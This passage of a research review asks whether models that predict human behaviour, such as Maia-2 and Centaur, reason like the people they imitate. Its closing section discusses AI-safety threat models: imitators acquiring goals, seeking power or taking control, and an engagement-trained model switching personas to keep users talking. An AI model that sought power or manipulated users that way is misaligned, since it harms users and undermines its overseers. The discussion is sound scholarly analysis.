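People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. Participants were right 82.5 percent of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong. With only two options, however, everyone who fails gives the same wrong answer. Some of the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong may also have had a debatable answer key, since people did no better than chance on them.

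Hu and Wang summarize three objections to reading much into such correlations. Vankov and colleagues found that telling a model to put in more effort barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that it could write at length about 2 + 2. Hu argued that the written text may help a model reach an answer without accurately representing the computation behind it. Dujmović compared a bird and a car to argue that similar behavior doesn't imply a similar mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that people and models respond similarly to the demands of a problem, not that they use the same algorithm.

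Hu and Wang's experiments give the similarity some support. Changing the effort setting on two models barely affected the correlations, but it also had little effect on the length of the text, so this was a weak test. Their arithmetic results are more informative. Sums that require carrying slowed people down significantly when written in numerals but not when written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. A general habit of writing more about questions that look hard would not easily explain this.

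The similarity is also fragile. When Hu and other colleagues trained smaller models to copy a stronger model's written reasoning, the correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, although the smaller models still wrote long chains of reasoning. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general match between token counts and response times.

### Whether written reasoning improves predictions

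A predictor could also write out reasoning about what a person will do. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried this with the choices13k gambles in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model to directly predict the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and another to write its reasoning first, with a reward for accurate predictions. Both were typically off by about 12 percentage points, so the reasoning did not improve accuracy. With an even smaller model, the version that reasoned first was off by about 23 points, compared with 13 for direct prediction.

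The written reasoning still affected the predictions. When the researchers gave the trained model's reasoning to the original, untrained model, its typical error fell from 26 points to 15. When they gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from 12 points to 26. This is good evidence that the model uses the text to arrive at its answer.

The model's written reasoning is not evidence that people reason the same way. The model was prompted to act as a psychological theorist, and much of its text consists of calculating average payoffs and discussing how people feel about risk. A participant may have done neither. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on artificial choices that always favored the higher average payoff, and its reasoning still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which had not influenced those choices.

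Asking a model to reason can make its simulation of a person less realistic. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of simulated business decisions, notes that step-by-step prompts may push a model toward a correct rule that people don't follow. For example, a model that works through the bat-and-ball puzzle is less likely to give the common wrong answer. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found that turning on the built-in reasoning of several Qwen3 models led to little or no consistent improvement in simulating users and sometimes made the simulation worse.

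Records of people's own thinking are more useful. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for theories of how people choose between gambles. When it was given transcripts of people thinking aloud, it produced theories that had a different structure and predicted new choices significantly better. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found that people's stated reasons were better predictors of whether they would buy a product than reasons a language model had invented for them. For example, one person doubted that plant-based ingredients could give enough protection, while a model that had read the same product description might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy.

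### Shared difficulty or shared process

A correlation between how long people take on problems and how many tokens models use shows that the same problems are hard for both. Researchers can test whether people and models also work through those problems in a similar way by comparing different attempts at one problem, which holds its difficulty constant.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used data from de Varda and colleagues' study to compare how long people spent on problems with how much reasoning models wrote. In visual puzzles where people infer a rule and apply it to a colored grid, the models wrote more about the puzzles that took people longer. On the same puzzle, however, people's successful attempts took about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, whereas the models tended to keep writing when they failed to find the answer, making their failed attempts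 longer. Some people apparently gave up early, since the fastest quarter of their failures involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

Estimates for a set of intuitive reasoning questions pointed the same way, but results for a third task were less clear. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so Wang compared different models on the same problem instead of repeated attempts by one model. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer a shared process from the earlier correlations.

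Better evidence for a shared process would come from cases where a particular way of thinking should lead to unusual response times. Most children find subtraction with borrowing harder, and those who borrow correctly should need more time for the extra steps. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger never borrows, so they should get 52 − 17 wrong without slowing down. A model that had learned only which problems are hard would predict a slow answer, while one that carried out the child's faulty procedure would produce 45 as quickly as it solved a problem without borrowing.

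Researchers could also check whether the model's answer depends on its intermediate steps. If a model playing this child writes that the units digit is 5, they could change the 5 to a 6 and see whether the answer becomes 46. If it stays at 45, the model probably reached its answer some other way. But passing this test would show only that the model uses the steps it writes, so researchers would still need response times or think-aloud records to show that real children use the same steps.

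## Inside Maia-2: knowledge that the imitated beginner lacks

A chess network doesn't write out any steps before it outputs a move, but researchers can read and alter the numbers it computes along the way. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this with Maia-2, which predicts human moves at whatever rating the user specifies.

Suppose White's knight is under attack. Maia-2 predicts that White will ignore the threat and take a pawn if the rating is set below 1100, but will save the knight if it is set to 2000. The network may represent the threat less reliably at the low rating, much as a beginner might fail to notice it. Jiao and colleagues call this skill-dependent knowledge encoding. Or the network may represent the threat equally well at both ratings but use that information differently when choosing a move, which they call skill-dependent knowledge externalization.

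### Positions where the rating decides the move

To compare these hypotheses, Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 of its rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They looked for positions where the predicted move was wrong at low ratings, changed to the best move at some higher rating, and remained the best move at every rating above that. About 2.28 million positions qualified. Of these, the researchers kept the 1,147,280 in which the predicted move at the lowest setting was a blunder.

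The board and the network's weights stay the same, so the stated rating alone causes the change. But this selection leaves out any blunder that Maia-2 predicts at every rating. It also depends on the moves Maia-2 predicted rather than the moves people played in those positions.

### Reading concepts with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property of the input from a network's internal activity. Let h be the list of numbers the network has computed at some stage, 1,024 of them in Maia-2. The probe multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

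P(concept is present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, h already contained the information in an easily readable form. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Kramnik, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in the self-taught program that inspired Leela.

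Jiao and colleagues tested 172 concepts that a program can check from the current board alone. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins and whether a player can capture the queen. The researchers trained separate probes for each concept and rating at two stages of the network, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50 percent.

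The probes averaged 96.0 percent accuracy at one stage and 95.9 percent at the other. Accuracy for a typical concept barely changed with the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes also worked at ratings they had not been trained on, and those trained at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest. The concepts also mattered to the choice of move. In 93.6 percent of the positions, Maia-2's low-rated move failed to deal with at least one concept that its high-rated move dealt with successfully.

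The 96 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because probes can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), probes of a language model trained on written records of chess games identified what was on each square 99.6 percent of the time, but probes of an untrained copy were still right about 75 percent of the time. Maia-2 also receives the whole board as input and processes it through many layers before the rating has any effect, so simple facts about attacked pieces may just survive from those layers. The small drop in accuracy at low ratings is more informative.

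When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they probed it and found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the model at higher stated ratings, while whether the player could capture the queen was equally readable at every rating. The encoding hypothesis fails for the 172 concepts, but it may therefore still be right about broader judgments, such as who is winning.

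### Getting better moves from the same network

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but it can't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing. Jiao and colleagues therefore changed the network in two ways to see whether the moves it predicts for low-rated players would improve.

In one experiment, they retrained only the output layer, which turns h into a score for each move and contains 8.2 percent of the network's parameters. They trained a separate copy for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, rewarding the best move at every rating. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so h stayed the same.

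The other experiment did not change any weights. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks Maia-2's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the features most associated with each concept, multiplied their activity by 2 to 20, and fed the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with random features. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in new positions.

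| Stated rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

(The first figure is above zero because the lowest band combines two rating settings, and Maia-2 already finds some of the moves at the higher one.)

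A made-up example shows how the information can stay readable while the move changes. Suppose h contains two numbers, one for the threat to White's knight and one for the appeal of taking the pawn. At the high rating they are 1.0 and 0.5, and at the low rating they are 0.4 and 0.5. The output layer picks the move with the larger number, so the model saves the knight at the high rating and takes the pawn at the low one. If the first number is zero when there is no threat, a probe that reports a threat whenever that number exceeds 0.2 is always right at both ratings. Doubling the threat signal at the low rating raises it to 0.8, so the model saves the knight. Retraining the output layer to give that signal twice the weight has the same effect.

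The example also shows that the two hypotheses overlap. Maia-2's output layer is the same at every rating and does not receive the rating as an input, so if the move changes with the rating, h must change too. The rating therefore changes what the network represents, but a probe can still detect these concepts.

### Whether retraining adds skill

The retrained layers were trained on the right answers, so they may have learned to play better instead of using information that Maia-2 already had. Jiao and colleagues checked this by training output layers only on the network's activity at the highest rating, where it already chose the best move. These layers still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest band, so the improvement didn't depend on learning corrections specific to the low-rated activity.

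They also tested each retrained layer on positions selected for other concepts. On average, the layers did worse there than the unchanged network in every band except the lowest. This is good evidence that retraining had not produced a generally stronger player.

It doesn't rule out a narrower kind of learning. The researchers had chosen each concept's positions so that the best move always dealt with that concept. A layer trained on threats to a piece on c3 could learn to save that piece whenever possible, which would work well in its own test positions but often badly elsewhere. The layer could learn this only because the threat was readable in h, but training might have added the response to the threat.

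Amplifying features is better evidence on this point because it doesn't retrain the output layer. It almost tripled accuracy in the lowest rating band, while amplifying random features had little effect, and probe accuracy changed by less than one point. So Maia-2 already had connections from these concepts to better moves but wasn't fully using them at low ratings. Retraining produced a much larger gain, perhaps because it added some new skill or because amplification is a crude way to use those connections.

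Karvonen found a similar effect in the language model trained on game records, even though that model has no rating input. Probes distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. When games began with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7 percent of the time against Stockfish's weakest setting. Adding the difference between its typical activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games raised its win rate to 43.2 percent. The model may have played weakly because the random moves made the game look like one between weak players.

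### How the computation changes with the rating

A higher rating can also make a model use more of its network. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a mid-sized version of Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. These heads combine information from different squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much this changed the score of a particular move.

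As the stated rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700. The average depth also increased for blunders, even though blunders became less likely, so the shift doesn't just reflect growing confidence in a good move.

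If Maia-2 works similarly, a higher rating changes more than the weight the network gives to finished information. At high ratings, the network also relies on later computations that have much less influence at low ratings. This shift resembles the way people plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but a deeper layer does not correspond to a longer plan. Litman found no clear difference in the shift between checkmates in one, two and three moves.

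### Look-ahead inside Leela

None of the 172 concepts involves looking ahead, although many blunders are bad only because of what the opponent can do next. The best evidence that a chess network can represent future moves comes from Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's move-choosing network without its usual tree search, using 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

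In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied the network's activity for one square from the changed board into its processing of the original. Doing this for the square where the player's second move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of 6.6 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Other squares had much smaller effects, except for the changed square and the one where the first move lands.

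Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. A probe identified the later move's square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a randomly initialized network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs that Leela looks at moves further ahead and evidence that it considers more than one line of play.

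This evidence is stronger than a probe alone could provide because changing Leela's activity changed its move. But it comes from difficult puzzles that Leela solved, and it doesn't show that Maia-2 looks ahead at any rating. Jiao and colleagues propose studying planning over several moves next. The case for unused knowledge would be much stronger if Maia-2 represents the opponent's winning reply even when it predicts a beginner's blunder, but if that reply can be decoded only at high ratings, part of the blunder would come from missing information.

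Leela can also find a good move and fail to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favored the right move but the final output did not, although signs of look-ahead remained. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to favor safer moves. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats on the network recovered 71.7 percent of the solutions. Leela wasn't imitating a weaker player, so unused knowledge in Maia-2 isn't necessarily a result of imitation, let alone deliberate concealment.

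### What a beginner may have missed

Neither study shows what human beginners notice. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, Sheridan and Reingold (2014) tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 24 novices as they solved chess problems. Experts' first look at a part of the board lasted longer if that part was relevant to the best move. Novices' first looks showed no such difference, but over the whole problem novices also spent more time on the relevant part.

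This suggests that beginners are slower to see what matters, but the analysis covered only problems that the players got right. A beginner who loses a knight may have missed the attack, or may have seen it and thought taking a pawn was more important. In both cases, Maia-2 can represent the attack internally and still predict the blunder. Its internal activity is therefore poor evidence of what the beginner knew, even when its prediction is correct.

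The reverse mistake is to judge a model's knowledge by its weak play, since poor output can understate that knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) similarly measured an average of 40 percent more factual knowledge inside three language models than in their outputs.

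## Whether matching mistakes requires running the same reasoning

Maia-2 can predict a beginner's blunder without missing the threat itself, but it might still have to go through some of the beginner's reasoning. Some writers on AI think that a very accurate predictor of people would have to reason much as people do, and might acquire goals in the process.

### From predicting errors to simulating thought

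The full argument goes like this:

1. Which mistake an agent makes depends on its intermediate thoughts, such as which threats a chess player notices.
2. A predictor with a low enough log loss must keep track of whatever the mistakes depend on, including those thoughts.
3. The best way to keep track of a chain of thoughts is to carry out something like it, so training pushes the predictor to do that.
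4. People usually think in order to achieve something, so the predictor may end up pursuing goals too.

Two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky each contain part of this argument. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) responds to people who hoped to build a superintelligent AI that only answers questions and has no goals. He argues that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it must choose what information to gather and how to attack each problem. He means the AI's own goal of answering well, not one copied from a person, and the essay isn't about imitating people.

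Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that to predict the next word of a text, a language model has to model the thoughts that led the writer to it, including the mistaken ones. This supports the first two steps, but Yudkowsky rejects the third. He argues that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, so it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as people do. An actress who knows someone well might predict that person's errors and act them out without being as error-prone herself.

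One of the essay's examples shows why a predictor may need different reasoning from the agent's. In it, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, as in "391, 17, 23". The writer only had to multiply 17 by 23. A predictor reading from left to right reaches 391 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Copying the writer's steps wouldn't help, because the writer started with the numbers that the predictor has to find.

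In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader also defended the third step. The reader accepted that you can predict things without simulating them, but argued that the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the closer the predictor must come to containing a simulation. The reader cited the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 and which people often summarize as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But the theorem is about how a controller's responses should match the system's states. It doesn't require the controller to go through the same steps as the system, so it gives the third step little support.

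This argument could be taken to show that an accurate predictor represents the agent's limits, that it executes the agent's steps, or that it acquires the agent's goals. People often confuse these three conclusions, but a small game shows how they differ. Two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The winning method is to leave a multiple of four. Ann doesn't know this, but she can look three moves ahead, which is enough to play perfectly with up to seven sticks. With more than seven, she can't see a forced win, so she picks at random.

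A predictor could search three moves ahead, as Ann does. It could instead predict that, with up to seven sticks, Ann will leave a multiple of four if she can, and that she will otherwise choose each legal move with equal probability. This rule reproduces her error distribution exactly for a pile of any size. It involves no search and no goal of winning, and it represents her limit as the number seven.

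### Representing an agent's limits

A predictor can sometimes do well without representing the agent's thoughts at all. Suppose a chess player notices a certain threat 70 percent of the time. After noticing it, the player saves the piece 95 percent of the time, and otherwise saves it by luck 10 percent of the time. The overall chance of saving the piece is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

A predictor that has learned only the 69.5 percent figure will do as well on this move as one that models what the player notices.

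The difference appears on the next move. If the player leaves the piece where it is and the opponent doesn't take it, the chance that the player missed the threat rises from 30 to 89 percent. Someone who has missed a threat will often go on missing it. If the player's awareness doesn't change, the chance of saving the piece next time is only about 20 percent, and a predictor that still gives 69.5 percent will be much too high. An accurate predictor needs an internal quantity that changes with the evidence about what the player has seen. So the second step of the argument is sound when thoughts have lasting effects, although the predictor itself doesn't have to overlook the threat.

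How strongly training pushes a model to learn this depends on how often it matters. In this example, tracking what the player has seen lowers log loss by about 0.53 nats on the second move. If one move in a thousand is like this, the average loss falls by only about 0.0005 nats. A model can therefore score very well on average and still lack a basic human limit that rarely affects the training data. This may be why Centaur could recall 256 digits.

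### Executing the agent's steps

In the book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system, which help specify what it would mean for a predictor to reason as the agent does. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or chips. A cash register and a shopkeeper with a pencil both add up prices, but they may use different steps and certainly use different machinery.

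The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Weak equivalence is close to behavioral equivalence. Strong equivalence is a strict form of algorithmic fidelity, in which two systems use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn looked for indirect evidence of strong equivalence, such as response times.

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument that two systems can behave the same way through different processes. In 1981 he imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation up to a certain length and building a machine that looks up its replies in the list. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence because the programmers had done all the thinking.

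A lookup table can also reproduce mistakes. There are 4,095 problems in which one two-digit number is subtracted from another without a negative result. A table could list the answer that a child with a particular subtraction bug would give to each, and a program could look up those answers without comparing any digits.

Such tables quickly become too large to build. There are about 4 × 10^19 subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers, and very roughly 10^44 legal chess positions. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, so its size doesn't defeat the argument. But a real predictor of conversation can't store all its answers, so it has to compute them from regularities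 in what people say.

This rules out the table, but a program could still match the agent's mistakes without following the agent's steps. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger. A program can predict this child's answers by working out the correct answer and then, if the units column requires borrowing, adding twice the difference between the units digits.

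| Problem | Correct answer | Child's answer | Program's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 − 37 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| 81 − 29 | 52 | 68 | 68 |
| 452 − 138 | 314 | 326 | 326 |
| 425 − 187 | 238 | 362 | 242 |

The program predicts the child's answer to all 4,095 two-digit problems. If the training data contained only those problems, no score on them could distinguish this program from one that follows the child's procedure. The two programs give different answers to the last problem in the table, which also requires borrowing in the tens column.

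An engineer could fix this failure by also adding 20 times the difference between the tens digits, which gives 362. With a similar correction for every other column, the program would still be quite short and would match the child's answers on subtraction problems of any length. But it would borrow correctly and find the right answer before changing it to the child's wrong one, whereas the child never finds the right answer. The program has to compare the digits in each column, because the child's errors depend on that comparison, but it doesn't carry out the steps that lead the child to those errors.

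Which method a network learns probably depends on what it can already do. The child's procedure is simpler for a network that has not learned any subtraction, but if the network has already learned to subtract correctly from millions of examples, adding a correction may be the smaller change. More varied training data also rules out more shortcuts, and a method that works for many kinds of problem is more likely to resemble the agent's own. This is the strongest argument that prediction leads to simulation. But Centaur-style models do noticeably worse on unfamiliar experiments, which suggests that they still rely partly on regularities specific to the experiments they were trained on.

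### Replacing a search with a shortcut

Limited computation can also keep a network from copying an agent's steps. People may think about a sentence or a chess move for minutes, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each word or move it produces. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that GPT-4 has to predict text that people worked on for hours, with perhaps 200 steps in a row for each word. That is too few to reproduce an hour of someone's thinking between one word and the next.

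A network can learn a shortcut instead of running the same reasoning. In the stick game, a simple program might search all 223,317 ways to play out a pile of 21 to find the winning move. Dividing 21 by 4 also gives the answer, because the remainder of 1 means the right move is to take one stick. A network trained on the results of many searches could learn this rule and find the move without searching. Leela's training is similar, since it rewards the network for favoring the moves that its tree search ended up favoring.

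A shortcut can fail in unusual situations. Suppose the rules of the stick game change so that players may take one, two or four sticks, and five are left. Ann still looks three moves ahead and sees that if she takes two, leaving three, she can win whatever her opponent does. A predictor with the old shortcut wrongly expects her to take one, which would let her opponent take the remaining four and win. A predictor that ran her search could have accounted for the new rules.

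Chess has no exact rule like this, so a network has to rely on patterns that hold in most positions. It will tend to go wrong in rare positions where an exception to these patterns decides the game. A predictor might therefore match a player's mistakes closely in ordinary games but predict the wrong ones in unusual positions.

### Whether Centaur models thought

Critics of Centaur argue that it predicts what people do without modeling how they think. *Not Even Wrong* bases this objection on what Centaur could learn from different data. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall a memory more easily simply because time has passed. ACT-R excludes such patterns, while Centaur could probably learn them from data that contained them. This is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory of cognition, since a theory should rule some things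 out. It is weaker evidence about what Centaur learned from the data it had.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer that a system works as people do because it performs like them. They gave five other language models information about one of Centaur's tasks, in which each choice affects which options come next. They report that models without Centaur's training could predict people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This supports the claim that a good fit doesn't prove a human-like process, but it doesn't show that Centaur lacks one. The test was also limited, because it covered only 300 decisions and the researchers estimated each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times at a setting that makes it nearly always repeat its top answer.

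Da Pelo and colleagues propose a scoring system in which half the points depend on whether a model has the internal mechanisms that a chosen theory of cognition requires. With their suggested weights, matching human error patterns is worth only a twelfth of the total. That may suit psychologists looking for an explanation of behavior, but someone who wants to predict mistakes would weight the scores very differently. Users also can't rely on the system to determine which theory of cognition is right, because they have to choose one before scoring anything.

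Da Pelo and colleagues also accuse Centaur's developers of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960, defines a mental state by its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other mental states, not by what it is made of. A functionalist can therefore agree that matching outputs is not enough. Block's machine gives the right replies, but it has no internal states that interact as beliefs and desires do.

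A functionalist would answer Centaur's critics that its internal organization matters, and that neither its scores nor its training objective reveals it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point about language models in general. It argues that at the level where an AI is a predictor of words, a person is a predictor of sensations, so we learn little from the description about how either thinks. Even if Centaur's developers didn't specify a mechanism, training may have produced one.

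This answer leaves open whether Centaur's mechanism resembles ours. For short-term memory, the evidence suggests that it doesn't. People can hold only a little in short-term memory, which affects how they carry out many other tasks. A memory without that limit plays a different role, so a functionalist should accept that Centaur doesn't model this part of human thought.

### Acquiring the agent's goals

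The last step of the argument matters most for AI safety, because a predictor with its own goals might act against people to achieve them. Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine several versions of this worry in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They start by observing that no human has ever taken control of all humanity. An AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person, so the better an AI imitates people, the less likely it should be to do this.

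They then apply Yudkowsky's 2008 argument to a system that imitates people. Such a system might contain a part that decides what to think about in order to predict accurately. More computers and more control over people could help with that goal, as with almost any other, so this part might try to get them. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would have no reason to believe it could, because its choices have only ever changed a calculation inside a computer. It needs to know a great deal about the world to predict people, but believing that its own choices affect the world would complicate its picture without improving its predictions. This is convincing for a model that learns only from fixed records, but less so for one that has seen its outputs change what happens next.

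In a 2023 post, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter don't dispute that, but they deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. To predict people, a system needs only the fairly good, somewhat lazy planning that people do, not planning that uses every available resource. Working out a plan is also different from carrying it out. A model predicting how someone would get computers manufactured might work out which emails that person would send, without sending them.

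In 2019 David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn to do things in the best possible way, because this is a simpler idea than doing them as a person would. Cohen and Hutter answer that a capable imitator could tell the two apart. Human mistakes in the training data make this easy. Suppose people make a mistake in 6 percent of their actions. After 100 actions with six mistakes, the evidence favors a model that predicts this rate over one that predicts a mistake only once in a thousand actions by about 150 million to one. But in situations where the records contain no mistakes, the evidence could even favor the model of a perfect agent. Cohen and Hutter think a good predictor would still reject that model, because it would be odd for people to act like people everywhere except in a few special situations.

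A different reply is that a model can produce an agent's behavior without sharing its aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a recent form of this simulator view, comparing a language model to an author and the people whose words it predicts to characters. In one example, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, it has to represent David's ambition, but it doesn't want the job itself. It could also continue a story in which Linda outwits him.

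According to this reply, a model can simulate a goal without having it, but the simulated goal can still cause harm. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that power-seeking could still appear in a model trained to predict agents who seek power. David's ambition affects nobody if the model's words are only a story, but if a program sends the emails that the model writes for David, a real person gets a lukewarm reference, whether or not the ambition belongs to the model. Cohen and Hutter's distinction between making a plan and carrying it out doesn't prevent that harm, because the program carries out whatever the model writes.

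These replies also apply less well to the AI systems most people use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that today's leading language models are no longer pure predictors. Developers train them further with reinforcement learning and use a KL-divergence penalty to keep them close to the original predictor, much as the Diplomacy agents stay close to human play.

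Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of such a model's behavior comes from the character it plays. They describe a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that keeps the user talking. This goal would come from the reward, and neither the characters nor any person whose writing the model had learned to predict would have to share it.
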